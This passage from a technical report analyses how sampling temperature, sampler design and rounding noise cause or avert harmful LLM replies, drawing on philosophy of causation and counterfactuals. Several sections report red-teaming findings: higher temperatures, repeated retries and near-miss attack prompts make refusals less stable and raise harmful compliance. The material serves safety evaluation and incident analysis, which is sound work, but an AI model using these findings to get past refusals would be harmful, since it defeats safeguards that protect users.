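Suppose that for a different request "Sure" leads "Sorry" by one point. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" every time, so the harm probability is 1. At temperature 1 it is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. A developer moves the product from greedy decoding to temperature 1, the sampler draws "Sure" anyway, and harm follows. Since the move lowered the chance of harm, the probability-raising theories imply that it didn't cause the harm. That sounds right, because the harm happened in spite of the move.

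The same reasoning works less well in other cases. In a well-known example by Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices the ball, and it hits a branch and bounces into the hole. The slice helped cause the ball to go in, even though it made that outcome less likely.

A backup system creates the same problem for a sampler. Suppose a company keeps an old model that answers only when the main model is off. The old model gives harmful help with probability 0.05. An operator switches on the main model, which is the model of the running example, and it draws "Sure" and writes harmful text. Switching it on cut the chance of harm from 0.05 to 0.00247, but the main model would have written nothing if it had stayed off. The operator's action therefore seems to be a cause of the harm, although nobody would blame the operator.

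Philosophers call this pattern preemption. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, illustrates it with two mafia bosses. Don Corleone orders Sonny, who hits only half the time, to shoot a police chief. Don Barzini orders Turk, who never misses, to do the same. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief. If he had missed, guards would have taken the chief to safety before Turk could fire. Corleone's order therefore caused the chief's death even though it lowered his chance of dying from 1 to 0.5.

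### Two copies and one harmful reply

An event can also raise the chance of harm without causing it. Suppose a product sends each request to two copies of the model, A at temperature 1 and B at temperature 2, and shows the user both replies. On one occasion A opens with "Sure" and gives the harmful help, while B refuses. Running B had raised the chance that the user would see harmful text about twentyfold, from 0.00247 to 0.0498, so the chance without B was low enough to meet even Lewis's "much lower" condition. Running B therefore counts as a cause of the harm under both his account and the simple formula, even though the harmful text came entirely from A.

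Schaffer calls cases like this overlappings, because two processes could each have produced the effect but only one did. A defender of the simple formula can reply that the effect was harmful text *from A*, and that B didn't change the probability of that. The reply works as long as the two texts stay separate. It fails if the copies control an agent that deletes a folder whenever either of them approves, because the deletion is the same event whichever copy approved it.

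### Fenton-Glynn's definition

As Fenton-Glynn, in *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, sums up the difficulty, causes don't always raise the probability of their effects, and an event can raise the probability of something that isn't its effect. His solution (he is the same philosopher as the Glynn who defends deterministic chance) extends the Halpern-Pearl definition, with its rule that one may hold some facts fixed, from certainties to probabilities. In outline, $C = c$ rather than $c'$ is an actual cause of $E$ if $C = c$ and $E$ both happened and there are other facts $W$ such that

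$$P(E \mid do(C = c, W, Z)) > P(E \mid do(C = c', W)).$$

The "do" means that someone sets these facts from outside. $Z$ stands for events on the way from $C$ to $E$, at their actual values. The inequality must hold for every choice of these events on the left, including none.

In the backup case, let $W$ be the fact that the old model stayed silent. Given $W$, switching on the main model raises the chance of harm from 0 to 0.00247. If we also include the intermediate event that the main model drew "Sure", the left side of the inequality rises to 1. The inequality holds in both cases, so switching on the main model is a cause.

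For the two copies, the intermediate event is B's refusal. If B runs and its first token is "Sorry", the chance of harm is 0.00247, the same as without B. Because the chance is no higher, running B is not a cause. Fenton-Glynn's condition on intermediate events differs from the rival extension that Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb developed. Their paper, *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*, replaces interventions that fix a single value with "soft" ones that set a distribution. Fenton-Glynn argues that their account gives the wrong answer when a process starts but stops before producing the effect, as B's did.

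Researchers have already applied the definition to engineering problems. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents software that searches for causes of this kind in models of a lunar lander, an F-16 autopilot and a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In a small version of the car problem, one of two equally likely first steps leaves the car slower. By the paper's figures, the car fails to reach the top 69% of the time after the slower step and 30% of the time after the other, and the software reports the slower step as the cause of the failure. *Robot pouring* applies the definition to a robot that spills liquid and uses the result to choose different settings for the next attempt, which is close to how a developer would want to use a causal claim about temperature.

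### Where the verdicts are open to dispute

The move from greedy decoding to temperature 1 is awkward for Fenton-Glynn's account because the verdict depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the only variables are the setting, the token and the harm, the move lowers the chance of harm from 1 to 0.73. Holding other facts fixed doesn't reverse this, so the move is not a cause. But sampling code usually has two branches, one that takes the most likely token and one that draws at random. If the modeller gives each branch its own variable and holds fixed that the greedy branch produced nothing, the move raises the chance of harm from 0 to 0.73 and counts as a cause. The greedy branch then has the same formal role as the old model in reserve.

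Both models describe the code correctly. The simpler one is preferable here because the two branches read the same probabilities and can end in the same token. The move changed only how the code reached "Sure". The definition doesn't determine which model to use, so a person has to make that judgement.

The accounts also differ in how they treat the noise. Fenton-Glynn's inequality gives the same result for every harmful reply at temperature 1, so the choice of 1 rather than 0.7 is a cause of them all. Halpern puts the chance into the background variables, and on this approach the choice made no difference to replies whose noise numbers would have given "Sure" at 0.7 too. Rafieioskouei and colleagues reject Halpern's approach because it limits what one can say about systems whose own actions are noisy. This is a reasonable objection for a car on a slippery hill, but a weaker one for a sampler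 whose noise is known.

Fenton-Glynn's definition also counts any increase, however small. Using temperature 1 rather than 0.99 raises the harm probability from 0.00233 to 0.00247, so it qualifies as a cause just as using 1 rather than 0.7 does. Lewis's "much lower" condition would exclude the smaller change, but its boundary is vague. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, object more generally to all-or-nothing verdicts. They compare someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops one two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. The standard definitions count the dropped match as a cause of the fire in both cases and don't distinguish between them. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that averages over many possible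 sets of fixed facts, so that a cause which works only through a fluke can score lower. For a setting such as temperature, the ratio of thirteen is already more informative to a developer than the label "cause".

### Less stable refusals

The ratio of thirteen comes from an invented model. Larsen's experiment, revised in October 2026, measured the effect of temperature on four real models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On average, 7.8% of the harmful requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama's rate rose most, from 5.1% to 23.6%, and Gemma's rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. Qwen 3 started highest, at 12.0%, and stayed at about 18% from temperature 0.3 upwards.

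Some of these changes came from the judge, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was itself sampling at temperature 1. Larsen checked this using requests to which a model gave identical replies under all five seeds at temperature zero. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama, but to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero therefore came from random sampling in the judge. The true number may be higher because the check covers only identical replies. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models.

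Judge noise probably doesn't explain the whole rise with temperature, although borderline replies are harder to label and may become more common at higher temperatures. Larsen also recomputed the results for the Llama and Qwen 2.5 replies on which two different judges agreed. Across all temperatures and seeds, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Many of the changes were also mild. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share for the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

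Yet the models complied least often at temperature 1. Incoherent text may be part of the reason. But even if every reply is coherent, refusals can become less stable without harm becoming more frequent, because temperature is a mixed cause in Eells's sense. Extending the running example to 100 harmful requests shows how. "Sure" leads by 1 point on three of them, "Sorry" leads by 2.5 on ten, and "Sorry" leads by 6 on the other 87.

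| Temperature | Expected harmful replies per 100 | Requests with mixed replies in five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 1.3 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 29 |

Of 100 requests, three always get harmful replies under greedy decoding and the other 97 never do. At temperature 1, the three are sometimes refused, which removes about 0.8 harmful replies, and the 97 sometimes get harmful replies, which adds about 1.0. The average therefore rises only slightly, from 3 to about 3.2 per hundred, but both changes make replies less predictable. At higher temperatures, the added harm outweighs the harm removed, because many more requests can change from refusal to harm than from harm to refusal.

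Measurements on real models roughly follow this pattern. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeatedly sampled replies to 100 malicious prompts under different decoding settings. The average chance that a single attempt produced a harmful reply stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the harm probabilities of individual prompts spread out considerably. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts. At temperatures up to 1, between 3.0 and 4.1% of replies were unsafe on one set and between 5.2 and 6.4% on the other. At 1.3, these rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At 1.6, the model fulfilled no requests on the first set because its output had degenerated. A low compliance rate at a very high temperature can therefore mean that the model has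 stopped making sense, as Larsen suspected.

Even if the average stays flat, users who try again may still get a harmful reply. For the 454 model-prompt pairs that had produced at least one compliant reply, Larsen calculated that a persistent user would need a median of two attempts to get one. That figure excludes prompts like the one in the running example, which would most likely produce no compliant replies in twenty attempts.

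### Larger models and harder prompts

Larsen's models are small, and the paper leaves open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, extend the range to 27 billion parameters. They recorded which of 2,650 prompts each of seven open models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the replies to refused prompts were still coherent refusals. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worst, with 84% on the hardest set of prompts, but a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than the smaller Gemma models, so size alone doesn't predict the result.

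For 14.5 to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and not a refusal. These figures overstate the danger because the test included harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. When a model had answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to 1.4% of its replies at temperature 2 were harmful.

Howard and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the temperature unchanged. Their system first generates the opening of the reply greedily. If the opening matches known refusal phrases, the system completes the refusal greedily. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples a reply at the high temperature. The share of refusals preserved rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. With this check, raising the temperature has little effect on whether the model refuses, so whether temperature causes lost refusals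 depends on what else the developer has built around the sampler.

Other results show harm rising with temperature, unlike the flat average. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) used prompts designed to overcome refusals, and in most of its models harmful compliance rose steadily between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose rate barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found a similar rise in two models that reason at length before answering, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on one set of attacks. Raising top-p or top-k had a similar but milder effect.

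The type of prompt may explain much of the difference. When an attack nearly works, "Sorry" is only slightly more likely than a compliant opening, so a modest rise in temperature is enough to produce many harmful replies. If a model already complies about half the time, as Nemotron did, a higher temperature turns about as many harmful replies into refusals as refusals into harmful replies, and the average hardly changes. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation. Outside researchers can't test it on the newest Claude and Gemini models, whose temperature is fixed.

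## What the model would have written if something else had been different

A person who has received a harmful reply will usually want to know about that reply rather than how often harmful replies occur. They may ask whether it would have been harmless at a lower temperature or after a differently worded prompt. The answer depends on what we assume about the random draw. Philosophers have argued over a simple version of this problem since 1978, when Michael Slote published an example by Sidney Morgenbesser. In a common telling, you bet on tails while a fair coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people find it obvious that you would have won if you had bet on heads.

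Slote disagreed because his theory implied that the claim was false. He replied that if the coin was random, it might have come up differently, and then you would have lost. By the same reasoning, nobody could say that the model in the running example would have refused at a temperature of 0.7, because "Sure" would still have had a probability of 0.00019.

### Whether the coin would still have landed heads

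In David Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Morgenbesser's coin, where you bet on tails and the coin lands heads, is a hard case for this theory. Among worlds where you bet on heads instead, one where the coin lands heads matches the actual toss, while one where it lands tails matches your actual loss. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that either the toss or the loss could have the wider consequences, so Lewis's rules for comparing worlds don't reliably favour the world where the coin lands heads. *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* explains that Lewis meant those rules, published in 1979, for deterministic worlds. He returned to chance in a 1986 postscript.

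Lewis also treated "it might not have happened" as contradicting "it would have happened". Alan Hájek takes this idea furthest, arguing that most ordinary claims about what would have happened are false, because there was nearly always some small chance of a different outcome. On his view, an investigator should state only probabilities, for example, that at a temperature of 0.7 the model would have had a 99.98% chance of refusing.

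Other philosophers keep the intuition by holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the change they are imagining. Jonathan Bennett, Dorothy Edgington and Schaffer all favour versions of this rule. Your bet had no effect on the coin, so in the imagined case the coin still lands heads. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, builds a theory on the same idea, and *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* applies it to the coin with one equation:

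$$W = B \times H$$

Here $B$ is 1 if you bet on heads, $H$ is 1 if the coin lands heads, and $W$ is 1 if you win. In fact $B$ was 0 and $H$ was 1. Changing $B$ to 1 and keeping $H$ at 1 makes $W$ equal to 1, so you would have won. Noordhof prefers to hold fixed what is probabilistically independent of the bet. Schaffer objects that your chance of losing was one half whichever way you bet, so this test would hold your loss fixed too. Noordhof has published a reply.

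Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, doubts the intuition that the coin would still have landed heads if the bet had been different. She suggests going back to the moment before the bet, changing the bet and letting events run again. If the coin is truly random, nothing guarantees heads a second time. In her view, people overlook this because most everyday events are close to certain. A basketball shot with a 99.9% chance of going in would almost surely still have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different, so people rarely notice the difference between "would have" and "very probably would have". She credits Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, with a similar point.

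In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2021) argues against the intuition with a case in which infinitely many isolated coins all happen to land heads. According to the intuition, any one of them would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a mixture of infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. One coin can't change whether there is such a mixture, so the others land in a mixture exactly when the whole collection does. If equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, that coin would therefore still have landed heads if the whole collection had landed in a mixture. The same is true of every coin, so all the coins would have landed heads in a mixture that includes tails, which is impossible. Goodsell concludes that the intuition is unreliable even for one coin. Kit Fine denies that equivalent suppositions must have the same consequences, which blocks the argument.

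### Treating the noise as the coin

Most of this dispute doesn't apply to a sampler. If a system gives each request its own seed, rewording the prompt or lowering the temperature moves the boundary between "Sorry" and "Sure" without changing the noise number. The rule about causal independence therefore lets us hold that number fixed, as it does the result of Morgenbesser's coin. It doesn't let us hold the token fixed, because the token depends on the prompt. The generator is also a deterministic program, whatever one thinks about deterministic chance. Loewenstein accepts that a deterministic coin would have landed the same way, so her doubts don't extend to the generator. Goodsell's puzzle needs infinitely many coins, and a sampler makes only finitely many draws.

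A same-noise counterfactual is the output that the system would have produced with one thing changed and the same sampler noise. The harmful reply in the running example came from a noise number of 0.9990. At a temperature of 0.7, the boundary would have been 0.99981, so the same number would have given "Sorry". The model would therefore have refused, provided that the computer calculates the same probabilities each time, which it doesn't always do.

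To say what a model would have written, someone has to know which random quantity to hold fixed. *counterfactuals thick and thin* shows why with a bet on a coin toss. You guess heads and the coin lands tails. Normally one would hold the coin's result fixed and say that it would have landed tails whatever you guessed. But one could instead hold fixed the mismatch between your guess and the coin, so that if you had guessed tails, the coin would have landed heads. That is silly for a coin, because everyone knows roughly how coins work. With a sampler, an engineer has to read the code to find out what the noise is and how it selects a token.

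### One noise number for every token

The sampler in the running example, which uses a single random number to pick a place on a line, is an interval sampler, also known as inverse transform sampling. The main alternative is Gumbel-max sampling, which uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

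For each token $i$, the generator produces a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and the first formula turns it into a noise value $g_i$, whose distribution is roughly bell-shaped with a long tail on the high side. The sampler adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_i$ and chooses the token with the highest total, so it chooses each token with probability exactly $p_i$. Adding the noise to the token's score divided by the temperature gives the same choice, because that value differs from $\log p_i$ by the same amount for every token.

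In the running example, "Sorry" has a score of 6 and "Sure" has a score of 0, so "Sure" is chosen only if its noise is more than 6 higher. This happens once in 404 draws, which matches the probability of sampling "Sure". If the noise is −0.9 for "Sorry" and 5.6 for "Sure", the totals are 5.1 and 5.6, and the harmful reply begins. With the same noise at a temperature of 0.7, the score of "Sorry" would have been 8.57 and its total 7.67, above the 5.6 for "Sure", so the model would have refused.

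### Why reusing the seed is not enough

Starting the random number generator from the same seed keeps the noise the same if the change comes before the reply begins, since the sampler uses no noise to read the prompt. It fails if an engineer changes a token in the middle of a reply and lets the model continue from there. Chatzi and colleagues explain that the altered text is now part of the input, so the sampler has fewer tokens left to draw.

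If an engineer replaces a token in a reply and restarts the generator with the same seed, every later token gets noise from the wrong place in the sequence. For example, the toy generator from the first part of this report produces 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875 from a seed of 7, and a four-token reply uses these numbers in order. If the engineer replaces the second token and restarts, the generator begins again at 0.375, so the third token uses 0.375 instead of 0.5, and the fourth uses 0.0625 instead of 0.6875. A similar shift happens in a long conversation with a single generator if a changed first reply is longer than the original, because it uses up more numbers.

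Chatzi and colleagues solve this by storing the random number generator's internal state at each step while the model writes. To find out what would have followed a different token, their algorithm copies the reply up to that token and puts in the replacement. For each later step, it restores the stored state to regenerate the original noise, recomputes the probabilities from the altered text, and chooses the token with the highest total of log-probability and noise. Storing the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at each step, while the state takes only 16 whole numbers in PyTorch, a common programming library.

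The researchers tested the method on a story that Llama 3 8B had written at a temperature of 0.9, about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magic island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the old story almost exactly until the captain found the island, but ended with her reunited with a lost love. The new name had changed the later probabilities enough to turn a sad ending into a happy one, though a captain's name should hardly matter to the plot. In another test, deleting the word "trusty" changed nothing else in the story until its final phrase.

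They also made 4,000 single-token changes to replies by Llama 3 and a Ministral model. At every temperature they tried, continuations sampled with the original noise stayed closer to the original text, on average, than those sampled with fresh noise. A safety investigator can't assume a small edit will have a small effect, but using fresh noise exaggerates that effect.

A same-noise comparison can also show effects that don't appear in averages. Llama 3 invented 114 people for a fictional census, and the men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed each person's sex and kept the noise the same, income stayed the same or fell for most of the men who became women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women who became men.

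### Working back from a finished text

Often nobody has stored the noise, and the investigator has only the text and access to the model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for inferring noise that could have produced the text. If the model wrote "Sure", the total for "Sure" (its score plus noise) must have been the highest. For each position in the text, the algorithm draws a random value for the winning total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts each token's score to leave the noise. It then runs the changed model with this noise. If the new text is longer than the original, the algorithm draws fresh noise for the extra tokens.

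This process gives one of many plausible reconstructions, so the investigator repeats it and counts the outcomes. In the running example, the investigator can infer from the text only that the noise for "Sure" exceeded the noise for "Sorry" by more than 6. In about 92% of reconstructions, the lead is below 8.57, and the model would have refused at a temperature of 0.7. In the other 8%, it would still have complied. Someone with the stored noise could tell which would have happened.

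Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to find out how existing sentences would have read if an edited model had written them. They altered GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences and still in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too, and in one sentence the museum's founder went from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to a Pope Hadrian in 1108. A developer could use the same method to estimate whether a safety patch would have prevented a particular harmful reply, though the estimate would depend on assuming that the original sampler used Gumbel-max.

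### Two samplers, two answers

That assumption matters because two samplers with the same token probabilities can still differ in what they would have produced if something else had been different. Suppose that a model's first token determines whether the reply will refuse, comply or hedge (give partial help with many caveats), and that a change to the prompt makes refusal less likely.

| | Refuse | Comply | Hedge |
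|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the original prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability with the changed prompt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New probability divided by old | 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Interval with the original prompt | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Interval with the changed prompt | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |

The model complied with the original prompt. If it used an interval sampler and the noise number was 0.78, the changed prompt would have produced Hedge, because 0.78 now falls in the last interval. This is odd, because the change raised the probability of Comply, and by a larger factor than the probability of Hedge.

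A Gumbel-max sampler can't switch in this way. The changed prompt adds $\log(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.51$ to the total for Comply and $\log(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.41$ to the total for Hedge, and subtracts 0.92 from the total for Refuse. Comply already had the highest total and gains the most, so the model would still have complied, whatever the noise was.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call this property counterfactual stability. If the actual outcome was $i$, its probability was $p_i$, and the change would have made that probability $p'_i$, then the outcome could have been $j$ instead only if

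$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

The outcome can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original outcome's. Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition.

With an interval sampler, what the model would have written can depend on the order of the tokens. If Comply is at either end of the line, a model that complied with the original prompt would always have complied with the changed one. If Comply is in the middle, the model would have switched to Hedge in a third of cases. The order is usually arbitrary, so Ravfogel and colleagues reject interval samplers as a basis for counterfactuals.

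No amount of testing can tell the samplers apart by their output, because both comply with the original prompt 30% of the time and with the changed one 50% of the time. Statisticians say that the data don't identify the counterfactual. Depending on the sampler, anywhere from none to all of the replies that complied with the original prompt would still have complied with the changed one, and the rest would have hedged.

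### A fact about the code or a convention

Oberst and Sontag wanted to know whether a hospital patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. Nobody can observe the noise that affected a patient's outcome, so they had to assume counterfactual stability, which they acknowledge no data could test. In their demonstration with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, the method implied that a tenth of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. Individual cases showed why this was too optimistic. The policy stopped treatment while patients' blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model it came from had no data on blood sugar.

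A sampler's developer, by contrast, can look up the rule it follows, so in a particular incident there is a correct answer to what the model would have written. If the product used the interval sampler above and the noise number was 0.78, the changed prompt would have produced Hedge. An investigator who analyzed the incident with Gumbel-max would wrongly answer Comply. Counterfactual stability is a property of some samplers, not of what the network has learned, because the same weights can run with a sampler that has it or one that doesn't.

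Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max also loses its stability guarantee under top-k and top-p sampling, which cut off unlikely tokens. Suppose that a top-k setting excluded Hedge from the original draw but would have included it after the change. Hedge's noise may have been high enough to beat Comply, so Hedge could be chosen after the change even if its probability grew no faster than Comply's. In the paper's experiments with these settings, however, reusing the original noise still kept the new text closer to the old.

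If nobody can find out which sampler the product used, the choice between them is a matter of convention. Gumbel-max may be preferable because it doesn't depend on token order and avoids surprising switches. Ravfogel and colleagues also connect it to psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent random noise and the highest total wins. With more than two options, this process gives the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. But they concede that this is mainly an appeal to precedent, since a sampler need not follow Thurstone's model.

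Later research has further weakened the case for Gumbel-max. Oberst and Sontag knew of no method besides Gumbel-max that was stable and could reproduce any set of probabilities, but other researchers have since found some, and these can give different counterfactuals. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and found that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to rule out. An investigator who adopts Gumbel-max by convention should therefore say so and check whether the conclusion holds under a different method.

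Even when the code is available, whether a better prompt would have protected a particular user can depend on whether the developer used the interval sampler or Gumbel-max, although switching between them doesn't change how often any reply appears. This seems strange, and one can object to relying on the code for that reason. But individual events often depend on details that nobody chose for their effects, such as the exact moment a driver set out. To judge how well the developer designed the product, one can instead use the harm probability, which is the same for both samplers.

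### Tokens that change their meaning

Keeping the noise the same can also mislead when tokens are only labels. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which an AI agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Noise that favoured the token "2" in the first scene still favours it in the second, which makes a cautious agent look reckless. If the second scene has more options than the first, the extra ones also have no noise to carry over.

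An alternative method works with the type of action instead of the token. It first infers the noise behind the agent's cautious action, then uses this noise to work out how likely the agent would have been to act cautiously in the new scene. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities of the actions of each type to match. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so outsiders can apply it to a model whose sampler they can't inspect. Its main drawback is the large number of samples it requires.

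In one test, the researchers altered how GPT-2 XL represents gender and computed counterfactual versions of 250 short biographies. The person's most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with the new method. In a test on emotional Reddit comments, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level noise and 2% with the new method. The researchers designed the new method to preserve the profession or the emotion, which makes these gaps less impressive. When another language model chose the categories, the gap for the biographies was smaller, at 38% against 12%.

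If the method used harm as its category, the obvious choice for a harmful output, it would carry the harmfulness over into the imagined case and make harm there more likely, even though the investigator wants to find out whether the harm would have happened anyway. The method also deliberately bypasses the sampler. It is better suited to studying how an agent with the same tendencies would have behaved in another situation than to determining what a particular system would have written on a particular occasion.

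### Whether a better prompt would have averted the harm

Suppose a model has a harm probability of 0.01 under a product's instructions, and would have had one of 0.005 under a reworded version. If a user received a harmful reply under the original wording, would the new wording have prevented it?

Running the new wording many times with fresh noise can't show that it would almost certainly have prevented the harm, even if most of the replies are harmless. An engineer might find that 99.5% of them are, but the old wording also gives a harmless reply 99% of the time with fresh noise. Nearly all of the 99.5% therefore comes from replacing an unlucky draw with an ordinary one, not from changing the wording.

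The right quantity is Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would have been absent without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Suppose 10,000 requests each have their own noise, which stays the same under either wording, and the old wording produces harm in about 100 of them and the new wording in about 50. The new wording would have averted half of the 100 harmful replies if all 50 of its harmful cases are among those 100, and all of them if none are. The probability of necessity is therefore between 50% and 100%, and the two harm probabilities can't narrow it further.

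| How the noise links the two wordings | Harmful replies out of 100 that the new wording averts |
|---|---|
| All the harm under the new wording falls on requests that the old wording also got wrong | 50 |
| The noise under one wording is unrelated to the noise under the other | 99.5 |
| No request leads to harm under both wordings | 100 |

For a single draw between a harmful and a harmless token, Gumbel-max gives the answer in the first row. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies a simpler condition, monotonicity, which here means that the new wording never causes harm where the old wording would have been safe. An interval sampler with the harmful token at the end of the line also gives 50%. Using fresh noise amounts to assuming the second row, which is possible in principle, but neither sampler works that way.

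The difference between 50% and 99.5% could decide a lawsuit. As Oberst and Sontag note, a patient who sues for malpractice has to meet the but-for test, which means showing that the harm would not have happened without the malpractice. If a court requires this to be more likely than not, 50% falls just short and 99.5% is easily enough. The stored noise would determine the answer for an individual user. If the harmful token covers the interval from 0.99 to 1 under the old wording and from 0.995 to 1 under the new wording, the change would have averted the harm for a noise number of 0.992 but not for 0.998.

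Longer replies complicate the calculation because changing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Even under Gumbel-max, the new wording can cause harm in some cases where the old wording would have been safe, and the probability of necessity can rise above 50%. The limits of 50% and 100% still hold because they depend only on how often each wording leads to harm.

When a change reduces the harm probability from $p$ to $p'$, the chance that it would have averted a given harmful reply is at least $1 - p'/p$ under any sampler. If the reduction is proportionally large, this chance therefore varies little between samplers. In the running example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the harm probability by a factor of thirteen, so the chance is at least 92%. A top-p of 0.99 cuts the harm probability to zero, so it would have averted every harmful reply.

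## Why the same prompt and seed may not give the same output

On a real service, the model's scores can shift slightly from one run to the next even when the prompt, weights, settings and seed stay the same. The probability of "Sorry", which we have treated as fixed in the running example, can therefore vary between identical requests. These shifts come from rounding, and they can change the text even at temperature zero.

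### Rounding and batches

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Many language models run in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

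A model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer to compute its scores. The order of addition is set by kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip (GPU). According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels that run a language model almost never add numbers in the order that the GPU's parallel cores finish their work. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab therefore disagrees with a common explanation for varying outputs, which is that the chip adds its cores' results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem in roughly this way.

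The lab attributes the differences to batch size instead. A service processes many users' requests together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't see or control other people's requests.

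To test this, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, at least on fixed hardware.

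### How a rounding error changes the text

Under greedy decoding, a tiny error matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, with the same text so far, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the two replies differ by a word, the model is continuing different texts, and nothing forces them to match again.

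Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Under greedy decoding in BF16, one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed to give identical replies across all 12 combinations on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. In FP32, a format that keeps about seven digits, this fell to 2.2%. On a harder test of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation was below 2 points. Longer texts contain more near-ties, and an early change can affect more of the text that follows.

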